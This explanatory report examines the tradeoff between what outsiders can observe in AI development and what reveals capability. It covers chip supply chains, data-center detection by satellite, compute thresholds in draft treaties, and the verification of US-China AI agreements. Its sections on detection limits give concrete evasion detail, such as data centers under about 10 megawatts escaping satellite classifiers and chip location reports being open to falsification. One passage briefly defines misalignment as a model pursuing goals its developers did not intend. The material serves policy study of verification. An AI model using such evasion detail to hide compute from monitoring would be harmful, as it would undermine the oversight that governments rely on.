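# The tradeoff between what can be observed and what reveals capability in AI development

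## What is the claimed tradeoff between visibility and relevance?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence, like earlier agreements on missiles and chemical weapons, has to limit something that governments can check. Writers on AI governance often say that the parts of AI development outsiders can see most easily, such as chip factories and large computing sites, reveal little about what an AI system can do, while the parts that reveal most, such as the finished model and its abilities, are the hardest to see. If they are right, negotiators face a tradeoff between limiting what they can count and limiting what worries them.

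Satellite images can help estimate how much computing power a data center has, but they don't show what an AI model trained there can do, such as whether it writes competent software or could help someone design a pathogen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry updated in November 2026, estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and chips equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick among AI chips. The research institute based these figures on satellite images, a model that estimates power from visible cooling equipment, company statements, and data on chip supply and efficiency. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists studied one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Tennessee. Visible-light images showed foundations,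 roofs, substations, turbines and cooling towers, but not the chips or the work they were doing.

### The stages from factory to use

The AI development pipeline runs from chip factories through chips, data centers, training runs and weights to capabilities and uses. At each stage, a different group of people normally knows what is going on.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. These machines print circuits onto silicon wafers. The manufacturer, its equipment suppliers and its customers know what a factory produces, and the governments that license the machines know part of it.

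The chips are small physical goods with measurable specifications, such as operations per second, memory, and the speed of their links to other chips. The designer, the seller and the first buyer know where a chip went, but its location becomes harder to trace after a resale. Because chips differ, analysts measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total peak performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that customers worldwide had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025.

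A data center for AI is a warehouse full of these chips, with substations, cooling plant and sometimes its own generators. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The operator knows what is inside, while the electricity company, the permit office and the neighbors know that the building exists and have some idea of how much power it draws.

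A training run leaves no visible structure behind. During the run, thousands of chips process data and adjust the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Laws that set compute thresholds, above which some duty applies, use the same unit. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second at its full rate needs a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26. The hardware therefore caps the size of a run over a given period, but the hardware alone is not enough to tell whether the owner made one large run, many small ones or none. The developer knows, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can make a fair guess from the chip-hours it bills.

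Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the code to run them, they make up the model. They are files that cost almost nothing to copy. A developer may limit copies to a few employees or publish the weights for everyone, and thieves may also have copies.

Capabilities are the tasks that a model can carry out. Developers can't read them off the weights, so they learn about them by testing. Tests can miss some capabilities, so at this stage even the developer, the best-informed party, knows only part of what the model can do. According to the *Summary* of its work on verification, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI work, judged in 2026 that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

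A model's uses range from answering customers' questions to planning a military operation. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' 2024 estimate. Often only the user and the company hosting the model know about a use, and a user who has the weights needs no outside host.

Data, algorithms and skilled people feed into this sequence from the side, mostly through the research that comes before a training run.

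### Two statements in one

The claim is that capability relevance rises and observability falls along the pipeline from factories to uses. Capability relevance is how much knowing about an object reduces uncertainty about what an agreement aims to limit. Observability is how reliably an outside party can establish a fact about an object, given a stated level of access.

The tradeoff exists only if both statements hold. If outsiders could test a rival's models as easily as they photograph its buildings, an agreement could limit capabilities directly, without restricting the buildings. If chip counts predicted capability as well as tests did, counting chips would be enough, and it would matter much less that the models stayed hidden.

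Strength in one half cannot make up for weakness in the other, and a result from information theory, the data processing inequality, explains why. Let C stand for a model's capability, X for the object an outsider watches, and Y for what the outsider actually sees of it. If Y depends on C only by way of X, then

I(Y; C) ≤ min[ I(X; C), I(Y; X) ]

where I is the amount of information that two things share. The term I(X; C) corresponds roughly to capability relevance and I(Y; X) to observability, and the smaller of the two sets the ceiling. A flawless count of an uninformative object can leave a government as ignorant as a blurred view of an informative one.

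Claims about relevance and observability also need different evidence. To test relevance, a researcher can take models whose training compute and test scores are both public and measure how closely the scores track compute. The result will depend on what an agreement aims to limit, since different facts matter for a ban on large training runs than for a ban on a military use. To test observability, a researcher needs records of what outsiders found, what they missed, and what access they had at the time.

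What can be observed depends partly on the observer's access. Verification gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says it typically works by detecting violations. The least intrusive form relies on national technical means, meaning satellites, sensors and other collection that a state runs itself, without the other side's consent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering instead. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's means of observation. *An International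 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows that wording for AI.

How visible a stage of AI development is depends on who is observing it, so any rating of its visibility has to specify the observer. National technical means such as satellites have gaps and may miss a well-hidden data center, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Inspectors inside a building can count the chips, which no satellite can do. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet.

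The table below states the claim as a hypothesis to test. It assumes an outsider who has national technical means and public information but no inspectors on site.

| Stage | Visibility, as claimed | Relevance to capability, as claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Very high | Very low |
| Chips | High | Low |
| Data centers | High | Low to medium |
| Training runs | Medium | Medium |
| Weights | Low | High |
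| Capabilities | Very low | Very high |
| Uses | Very low | Very high |

The hypothesis assumes that the steps are even. It is not obvious, for instance, that a chip small enough to carry by hand is easier to find than the building that houses thousands of them.

### Where the claim comes from

No single author put forward the claim in this form. It follows from the case for governing compute, the computing power that AI development consumes, which Sastry and colleagues set out at length in February 2024. The nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities, asked which ingredient of AI a government could realistically get hold of. They credited compute with four properties:

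- It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips, a big building and a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, while nobody can recall an algorithm after publication.
- It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications.
- Its supply chain is concentrated in a few firms.

They then rated both the ingredients and the product of training. On detectability, compute scored high, talent medium, and data, algorithms and the trained model low. The observability half of the tradeoff rests mainly on the contrast between compute and the trained model. The low scores for data and algorithms fit it less well, because both enter the process before training begins.

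The paper took a more mixed position on relevance. It called training compute "only a high-level proxy" for a model's capabilities and noted that finding a data center does not identify the models inside it. But it also held that the amount of compute, all else being equal, is among the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact. It cited scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, though it conceded that they predict this error better than they predict any particular skill. Researchers who did much to establish that compute is visible therefore also thought it informative, and they did not go as far as the strong claim that visible objects reveal next to nothing about capability.

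The argument appears in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board that gives the views of the board's independent scientists, not the UN's position. The board judged large-scale computing easier to monitor than data and algorithms because of its physical bulk. It considered current techniques for examining a model's inner workings too weak to prove anything reliably to another party. But it thought other facts could be verified now or soon: the amount of computing, its division between training and running models, the location of the hardware, the origin of training data, and whether a developer had followed agreed safety tests. The last of these comes late in the development pipeline, so the facts the board considers verifiable are not confined to the early stages.

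The brief has institutional authority but adds little independent evidence. It cites Sastry and colleagues, and Miles Brundage and Robert Trager, who co-wrote that paper, took part in the expert roundtable that informed the brief. More recently, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cited the same paper to support the claim that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that capabilities and training data are not.

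Ansari also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order (since revoked), and Britain's voluntary arrangements all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None established an independent technical way to check those figures. A quantity can be easy for a developer to measure but hard for anyone else to confirm, which is one reason to doubt that "quantifiable" and "observable" mean the same thing.

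### Why the question is practical in late 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a standing dialogue on AI, after weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for tighter rules, including a slower pace of development. Washington named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing named it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Under the statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and have a channel to report incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they were to meet by November. The announced terms do not limit development or include a way to verify such a limit.

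A commitment to pace development would have to be more definite, and its drafters would have to choose which stage of the pipeline it covers. Scher and Thiergart considered three example goals at different stages: tracking where chips are, confirming that nobody is using them for large training runs, and certifying tests of what models can do. In MIRI's account of that work, inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately with current technology. Confirming the absence of large training runs is harder, because most chips that run models can also train them. Evaluating the most advanced models remains difficult even if the tests are secure. This order of difficulty matches the claim, but it is the judgment of people who advocate such an agreement, and no government has tried one.

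Diplomacy between the US and China has so far touched on both the chips used to develop AI and the testing of finished models. On November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. They would share methods for measuring capabilities without committing to let each other do the measuring. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi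 Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), so a negotiated limit is not close.

Bessent nevertheless reported one substantive agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his statement that the two presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise concerns how AI is used, which is the end of the pipeline where, if the claim is right, neither government can easily tell whether the other is complying. The export restrictions they are still arguing about apply to chips, near the start of the pipeline.

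## What does capability relevance mean under different agreements?

A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips is highly relevant to a treaty that caps the size of training runs, but barely relevant to a promise that humans will decide on nuclear launches, because software that breaks that promise might run on a few dozen chips. Ranking the parts of the AI development pipeline by relevance therefore means little until we know what the agreement limits.

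The information inequality given earlier used a model's capability, C, as its target. If we replace C with G, the quantity an agreement limits, then the relevance of an object X is I(X; G). The same X can be highly relevant under one agreement and almost irrelevant under another. When inspectors count exactly what the agreement limits, X and G are the same, so X gives complete information about G.

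### Seven aims and what each one limits

Governments negotiating over AI could be after at least seven different things, from early warning of each other's big training runs to a ban on particular uses. The aims differ in the quantity to hold down, in the object closest to that quantity, and in which kind of mistake hurts more. A monitor can miss a violation, or raise a false alarm about a party that has kept its word. Suppose a missed violation costs M and a false alarm costs F. A government that puts the probability of a violation at p does better to act on its suspicion when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, which means when

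p > F / (F + M)

If missing a violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the government is justified in acting once the probability of a violation is just over 10 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, it should wait until a violation is more likely than not.

No instrument can determine M and F. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Mark Daley, who retold the episode in War on the Rocks in August 2026, reads each number as a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification,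 including the need to avoid worst-case thinking. In the formula, a worst-case planner sets M so high that any suspicion justifies action.

| Aim | Quantity to limit | Object closest to it | Costlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual warning of large training runs | Computation in undeclared runs | The training run, through records of chip use | False alarm, unless a lead would last |
| Cap on training scale | Computation in any one run | The training run | Missed violation |
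| Similar pace between rivals | Gap between the rivals' best models | Both sides' best models, tested alike | False alarm, while the gap is small |
| Limits on automated AI research | Speed-up a laboratory gets from its own models | The laboratory's internal use of those models | Missed violation, once progress accelerates |
| No dangerous biological or cyber capability | What a model enables someone to do in that field | The model under test | Missed violation for biology, nearer even for cyber |
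| No spread of weights | Number of unauthorized holders | The weight files and records of access to them | Missed violation |
| Limits on uses | Occurrences of the forbidden use | The system in operation and the people in charge of it | Missed violation in peacetime, either one in a crisis |

The last column is a judgment about consequences, and officials would dispute it.

A pact to keep rivals at a similar pace limits the gap between them, so errors that affect both sides equally cancel out. If analysts overestimate by a factor of two how much capability a given amount of compute produces, they do so for both countries and still get the ratio right. But differences in algorithms do not cancel. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, estimate that American models lead Chinese ones by about eight months and suggest that training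 efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on an older estimate of threefold a year. If the whole lead came from better algorithms, two countries with equal training compute would still differ in effective compute by a factor of about two on the slower estimate and nearly five on the faster one. False alarms are harmful under such a pact because a government that wrongly thinks it is falling behind will speed up, which the pact exists to prevent.

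For a ban on a dangerous capability, the most relevant thing to inspect is the model itself, followed closely by its training data. Fist and colleagues report that developers can filter out a very small fraction of the data and get a model that is generally capable but weak in one targeted field, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous. The filtering may not be permanent, because someone could later retrain the model on the missing data. *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, a German article in IPG-Journal, argues that states would need to open only the models most likely to pose security risks, and their datasets, to testing. It notes that American and Russian inspectors never examined whole nuclear arsenals either.

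Errors have different consequences in biology and cyber security. According to Fist and colleagues, biological attacks take less time and money than the defenses against them, so a missed violation could do irreversible harm. In cyber security, attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, so a false alarm that shelves a model with that skill takes a tool away from defenders.

Enforcing an agreement against the spread of model weights requires knowing who holds copies, and chip counts reveal little about that. A missed theft or leak is serious because nobody can recall the files. The MIRI agreement accepts this for models already published. It describes stopping people from using them as infeasible and would instead forbid large further training on them.

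Limits on how AI is used are the furthest removed from anything physical. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) discusses that statement alongside this year's talks. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts such limits with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had the same first stage, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron readings. A model's weights and code have no comparable physical sign of whether the system will escalate a conflict or disobey an order not to launch. In a crisis, a false alarm could be as dangerous as a missed violation, since a government that wrongly believes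 its rival has handed the decision to a machine may feel pressed to act first.

### A duty to declare large training runs

In Daley's deliberately demanding example, the United States and China agree that any AI training run using more than a specified amount of computation on covered chips must be declared in advance and monitored. The agreement does not limit the size of a run. Whether a run breaks the rule depends on its compute and not on how good the resulting model is, so a run just below the threshold is lawful even if it produces the best model in the world.

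Laws in each country would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified extracts from these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data, and ask for access when the evidence pointed to a breach. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

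The comparison with inventories comes down to accounting. Subtract the work that the records establish from the most that the known chips could have done, and the remainder U is the largest amount that could have gone into a hidden run:

U = (peak rate of known chips × time) − (computation the records account for)

If U is smaller than the declaration threshold, those chips cannot have carried out an undeclared run of that size in that period. A site with 100,000 H100 chips performs at most about 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, or 7.7 × 10^26 in 90 days. With a hypothetical threshold of 10^26, the records would have to account for at least 87 percent of the site's capacity, including idle time, and any unaccounted capacity would have to be carried over to the next period. This calculation doesn't use an estimate of any model's ability. It covers only the chips that the secretariat knows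 about, so hidden clusters would have to be found by other means.

Capability still affects how useful the warning is. The governments want to avoid strategic surprise, and as Daley points out, better algorithms change how much capability a given amount of compute yields. A threshold that once captured every worrying run may later miss some. The records would still be accurate and both parties would still be in compliance, but the governments would learn less from the warning. Compute is therefore fully relevant to judging compliance, but it is only partly relevant to the rule's purpose and becomes less relevant to that purpose over time.

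Daley calls a warning agreement weaker than a cap on capability, and he expects it to appeal only if three conditions hold. Both sides must expect to keep developing AI, neither can expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency catch-up effort must outweigh the gain from concealment. If the side that is ahead believes that being first is decisive, it has no reason to sign, although the side that is behind may be keen to. That belief would also change the table's rating for this aim, because missing one hidden run could then mean losing for good. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to less. The War on the Rocks article on their talks classes the new dialogue and incident channel as voluntary confidence-building measures.

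### Limits on how laboratories use their own models

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. They believed their employers were close to handing AI research over to AI systems. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' report, found the word "pacing" too vague to act on, so it proposed a definition. Policymakers would specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a laboratory crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from those activities to making existing AI more widely available, or to research on safety and society's defenses.

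Fist and colleagues sketch several possible thresholds and state that they offer them only as illustrations. One type concerns speed, such as a limit on how much models may improve on reasoning tests over a given time. Others are tied to a particular danger:

- For cyber risk, an AI system develops an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method such as RSA or AES.
- For biological risk, someone uses a system to design and make an effective weapon with less than a set amount of spending on commercially available equipment.
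- Misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, could have a threshold based on a laboratory's internal tests or on the harm that incidents cause.

Only the speed threshold is specific to automated research, and the facts relevant to it are inside the laboratory. Fist and colleagues list what outsiders would want to know, including which tasks staff delegate to models, how often a person reviews the work, how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Two companies with identical data centers could differ on all of these. One might rent its chips to customers while the other uses thousands of copies of its best model to develop the next one. A cap on the size of training runs would affect both companies the same way, because automated research can proceed through many small experiments that stay well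 below the cap.

Internal use is only an indirect measure of the speed of AI progress, which is what matters. Fist and colleagues allow that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. They also report conflicting evidence on whether progress has sped up so far. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models began a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A laboratory could automate most of its research without crossing a well-chosen speed threshold.

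Company policies describe the same danger in terms of capability. Google DeepMind's policy, quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), describes a risk from the misuse of "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". A test might show that a model has this ability, but not whether anyone is using it.

Which error is worse also changes over time in this case. While progress is steady, a false alarm diverts scarce researchers for little benefit, and Fist and colleagues do not argue that today's automation justifies pacing. In their most worrying scenario, large jumps in capability arrive every week or every day, and a missed violation would leave others almost no time to respond. They also doubt that every limit of this kind can be checked. One of the mock agreements they suggest for a verification contest permits reinforcement learning, a form of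 training by trial and reward, only to make a model better aligned. They think compliance with this agreement may be impossible to verify, even in principle.

### Four proposals, up to a thousandfold apart

Advocates of binding limits on training disagree widely about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds. These four are the MIRI draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues and three proposals published in 2025 by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

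| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licensing or monitoring from | Ban on computing speed above | Speed licensed or monitored from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | None | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
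| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

Scher and colleagues propose the lowest threshold and have the most drastic aim. They want to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, by which they mean AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They hold that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system and that a single failure could be final. In the formula above, M is then much larger than F, so it makes sense to forbid many harmless models to stop one harmful one. They set the cap slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, and counted between 50 and 100 existing models above it.

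The rest of their draft follows from the same aim:

- Models that predate the agreement may receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.
- Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Within 120 days, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a declared facility, and governments update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days.
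- Governments also restrict research into better algorithms.

At full speed, 16 H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size is therefore too slow for a forbidden run to be practical.

Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would both let developers work under license between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP and ban anything above that. This suits an agreement meant to supervise advanced AI and prevent a leap far beyond it. Hardware running at Miotti and colleagues' speed limit would take a little over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while hardware at Aguirre's would take less than four months, so outsiders would have much less time to react under Aguirre's limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose subtitle is *Building the Pause Button*, propose a single prohibition with no licensed band below it, which fits an agreement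 meant to stop development.

The proposals' aims don't fully explain the spread between them. All four are meant to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, and part of the gap probably reflects different guesses about where danger starts and how much margin to leave. That margin also shrinks as algorithms improve. If they kept improving threefold a year, then in a little more than six years a run at 10^24 FLOP would match a run at 10^27 FLOP today. At tenfold a year, it would take three years. This is why Scher and colleagues pair their compute cap with limits on research, which are much harder to police.

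### Does an agreement have to limit capability itself?

All these thresholds limit compute, but people fear what a model can do. A compute cap can forbid a harmless large model and permit a dangerous small one. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but that no one can confidently predict those before training, so compute serves as "an available proxy".

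Supporters of a halt can reply that their rule doesn't require measuring any model's capability, because inspectors only check how much compute was used to train it. The rule assumes only that models trained with less than a certain amount of compute are very unlikely to be dangerous. That can be true even if compute is a poor guide to which of two large models is better. The rule also bans many harmless models, which the drafters accept, though they allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

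The reply holds for a halt only if research restrictions keep algorithms from improving much and AI continues to need large amounts of compute. Scher and colleagues say that their plan would fail if a new approach needed far less compute. Capability testing would still help set the compute thresholds, which inspectors would enforce by counting operations. Someone had to examine models trained with about 10^22 FLOP to conclude that they have so far appeared innocuous, and the draft provides for evaluations of models in the monitored band so that officials can adjust the thresholds.

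The same reply is weak for a ban on biological capability. The data-filtering results that Fist and colleagues cite imply that two models trained with the same compute can differ sharply in the capability the ban covers, so the objection holds here and someone has to test the model. For some other agreements, capability is the wrong target. A government that promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches can break that promise just as easily with a mediocre model as with a highly capable one.

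## How visible are chip factories, chips and data centers?

Every compute threshold in those four proposals depends on officials knowing where the chips are, because they can't enforce a cap on training at a site they haven't found. Chip factories, chips and data centers differ in how easy they are to find. A factory for frontier AI chips would be very hard to miss. Chips are easy to count when they are sold but hard to trace afterwards. A large data center is recognizable from orbit, but one below a certain size looks like any other building.

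### Factories

A frontier AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly. A process called advanced packaging joins the two. Koopmanschap and Barten trace each step to a few firms. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, using ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It also dominates packaging, where no rival has comparable scale or yield (the share of chips that work). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

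A government that wanted a secret factory for such chips would have to reproduce much of this chain unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this infeasible today because the plant is so large and complex, and they expect it to remain so for the coming years. They make the argument in two sentences and examine no actual case, but the short list of suppliers makes it plausible. The argument applies only to frontier chips. If better algorithms allowed weaker chips to do dangerous work, a simpler factory would be enough, and building one in secret would become feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers using its chips, so inspectors would lose the ability to find data centers before they lost the ability to find factories.

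A chip factory's output is harder to establish than its existence. Satellites can show a factory under construction, according to Scher and Thiergart. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also say that visual and thermal images can reveal chip plants, but they would send inspectors inside to determine how many chips a plant makes. Without inspectors, outsiders have to infer production from sales and shipments, which is much easier when companies publish those figures.

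### Chips

Few companies sell AI chips, and Nvidia, the best documented of them, reports its AI chip revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, which combine that revenue with the company's disclosures of shipments. It is least confident in its estimates for Trainium, Amazon's in-house chip, because few analysts cover the chip and much of the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then assigns the chips to buyers, using sellers' statements, analysts' estimates and press reports.

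Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from these datasets that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, have a known owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

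The world total is given in chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents, in which case the number of physical chips would be different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million altogether.

According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, whose figures run to the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power by then, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese customers owned just over 5 percent. The five American companies are publicly traded and report their spending, so most of the world's AI computing power is fairly easy to attribute. Computing power in China is harder to attribute. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source there, at least by rated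 speed, and a count based on American sellers' disclosures would miss its chips. Epoch AI includes them in its total.

Outsiders can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is or what it is doing. Epoch AI leaves location out of its ownership data and counts rented chips as the cloud company's, even when an AI developer uses them. It began publishing separate estimates of who uses the chips only in September 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five large developers. Sales data also don't show when chips are put to use. Sellers record revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running in a data center until weeks or months later.

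Epoch AI's figure for China also leaves out chips smuggled into the country in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled in during 2024, though with significant uncertainty. That is about half a percent of the world's stock, and Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could bring China much closer to the American companies. Smuggling would matter more to an agreement that limits individual sites. If all of those chips were H100s, they could fill ten data centers of the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

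Governments have some ways to track chips after they are sold. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs records for a surge of imports far beyond what a region's declared sites need, and financial transactions for unusual purchases. Chips could also report their own location, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these reports could be falsified and that current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent this.

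An agreement could track new chips more reliably than old ones. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, officials would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. If that worked, they would need to search for hidden hardware only once, when the agreement began. That search would have to cover every AI chip already in the world, and the stock grows each year without an agreement.

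### Data centers

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and removing that heat usually requires equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

Epoch AI often reads about a site before looking for it in images. Its researchers learned from The New York Times that Amazon was building in Mississippi. They searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. Company announcements and local permits also lead them to sites. They find some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites that turned up during a search for a Meta site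 in Ohio.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that, as of late 2025, Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. By November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45 percent of deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. Some of the rise may come from the change of denominator, since deployed capacity excludes chips in transit or storage. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* describes 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The largest by power, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts, and the smallest have less than 50.

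Many of the sites missing from Epoch AI's data may be visible, because Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites, has concentrated on the United States, and leaves out sites that opened before 2024, with some exceptions. So neither percentage measures how much an outsider could find by trying. Epoch AI also relies on permits and company statements, which are much less available in some countries. An intelligence agency looking for a rival's data centers would probably have better images but fewer documents. Epoch AI warns that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

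### How small a data center can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centers can be reliably detected only above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need. The figure comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centers in satellite images. In his sample, it found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

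Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit comes from this one open study, that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. The largest missed site had 3.2 megawatts and the sample contained none between that and 10, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are invisible, since a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

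The perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to judge because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites behind it. If a program finds all n sites in a random sample, its true miss rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about 3/n. That is 10 percent for 30 sites and 1 percent for 300. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data center. At a rate of one in a thousand, a search of a million ordinary buildings would produce about a thousand false alarms.

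Apart from Clymer's sample, physical constraints also give reason to expect a limit near 10 megawatts. Smaller data centers need less cooling, and their equipment becomes the kind that ordinary buildings use.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and removes it with large water-cooled chillers or an array of tall cooling towers on the ground. This equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computing hardware fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but cooling towers are much more common at larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings.

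A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents gives off only about 1 megawatt of heat, and manufacturers' standard designs for that size use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same chillers. About 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers, and these buildings contain 19 percent of commercial floor space.

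A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and gives off about 100 kilowatts of heat. Its outdoor cooling units look like a kind of air conditioner found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings, so the site can't be identified as a data center from above.
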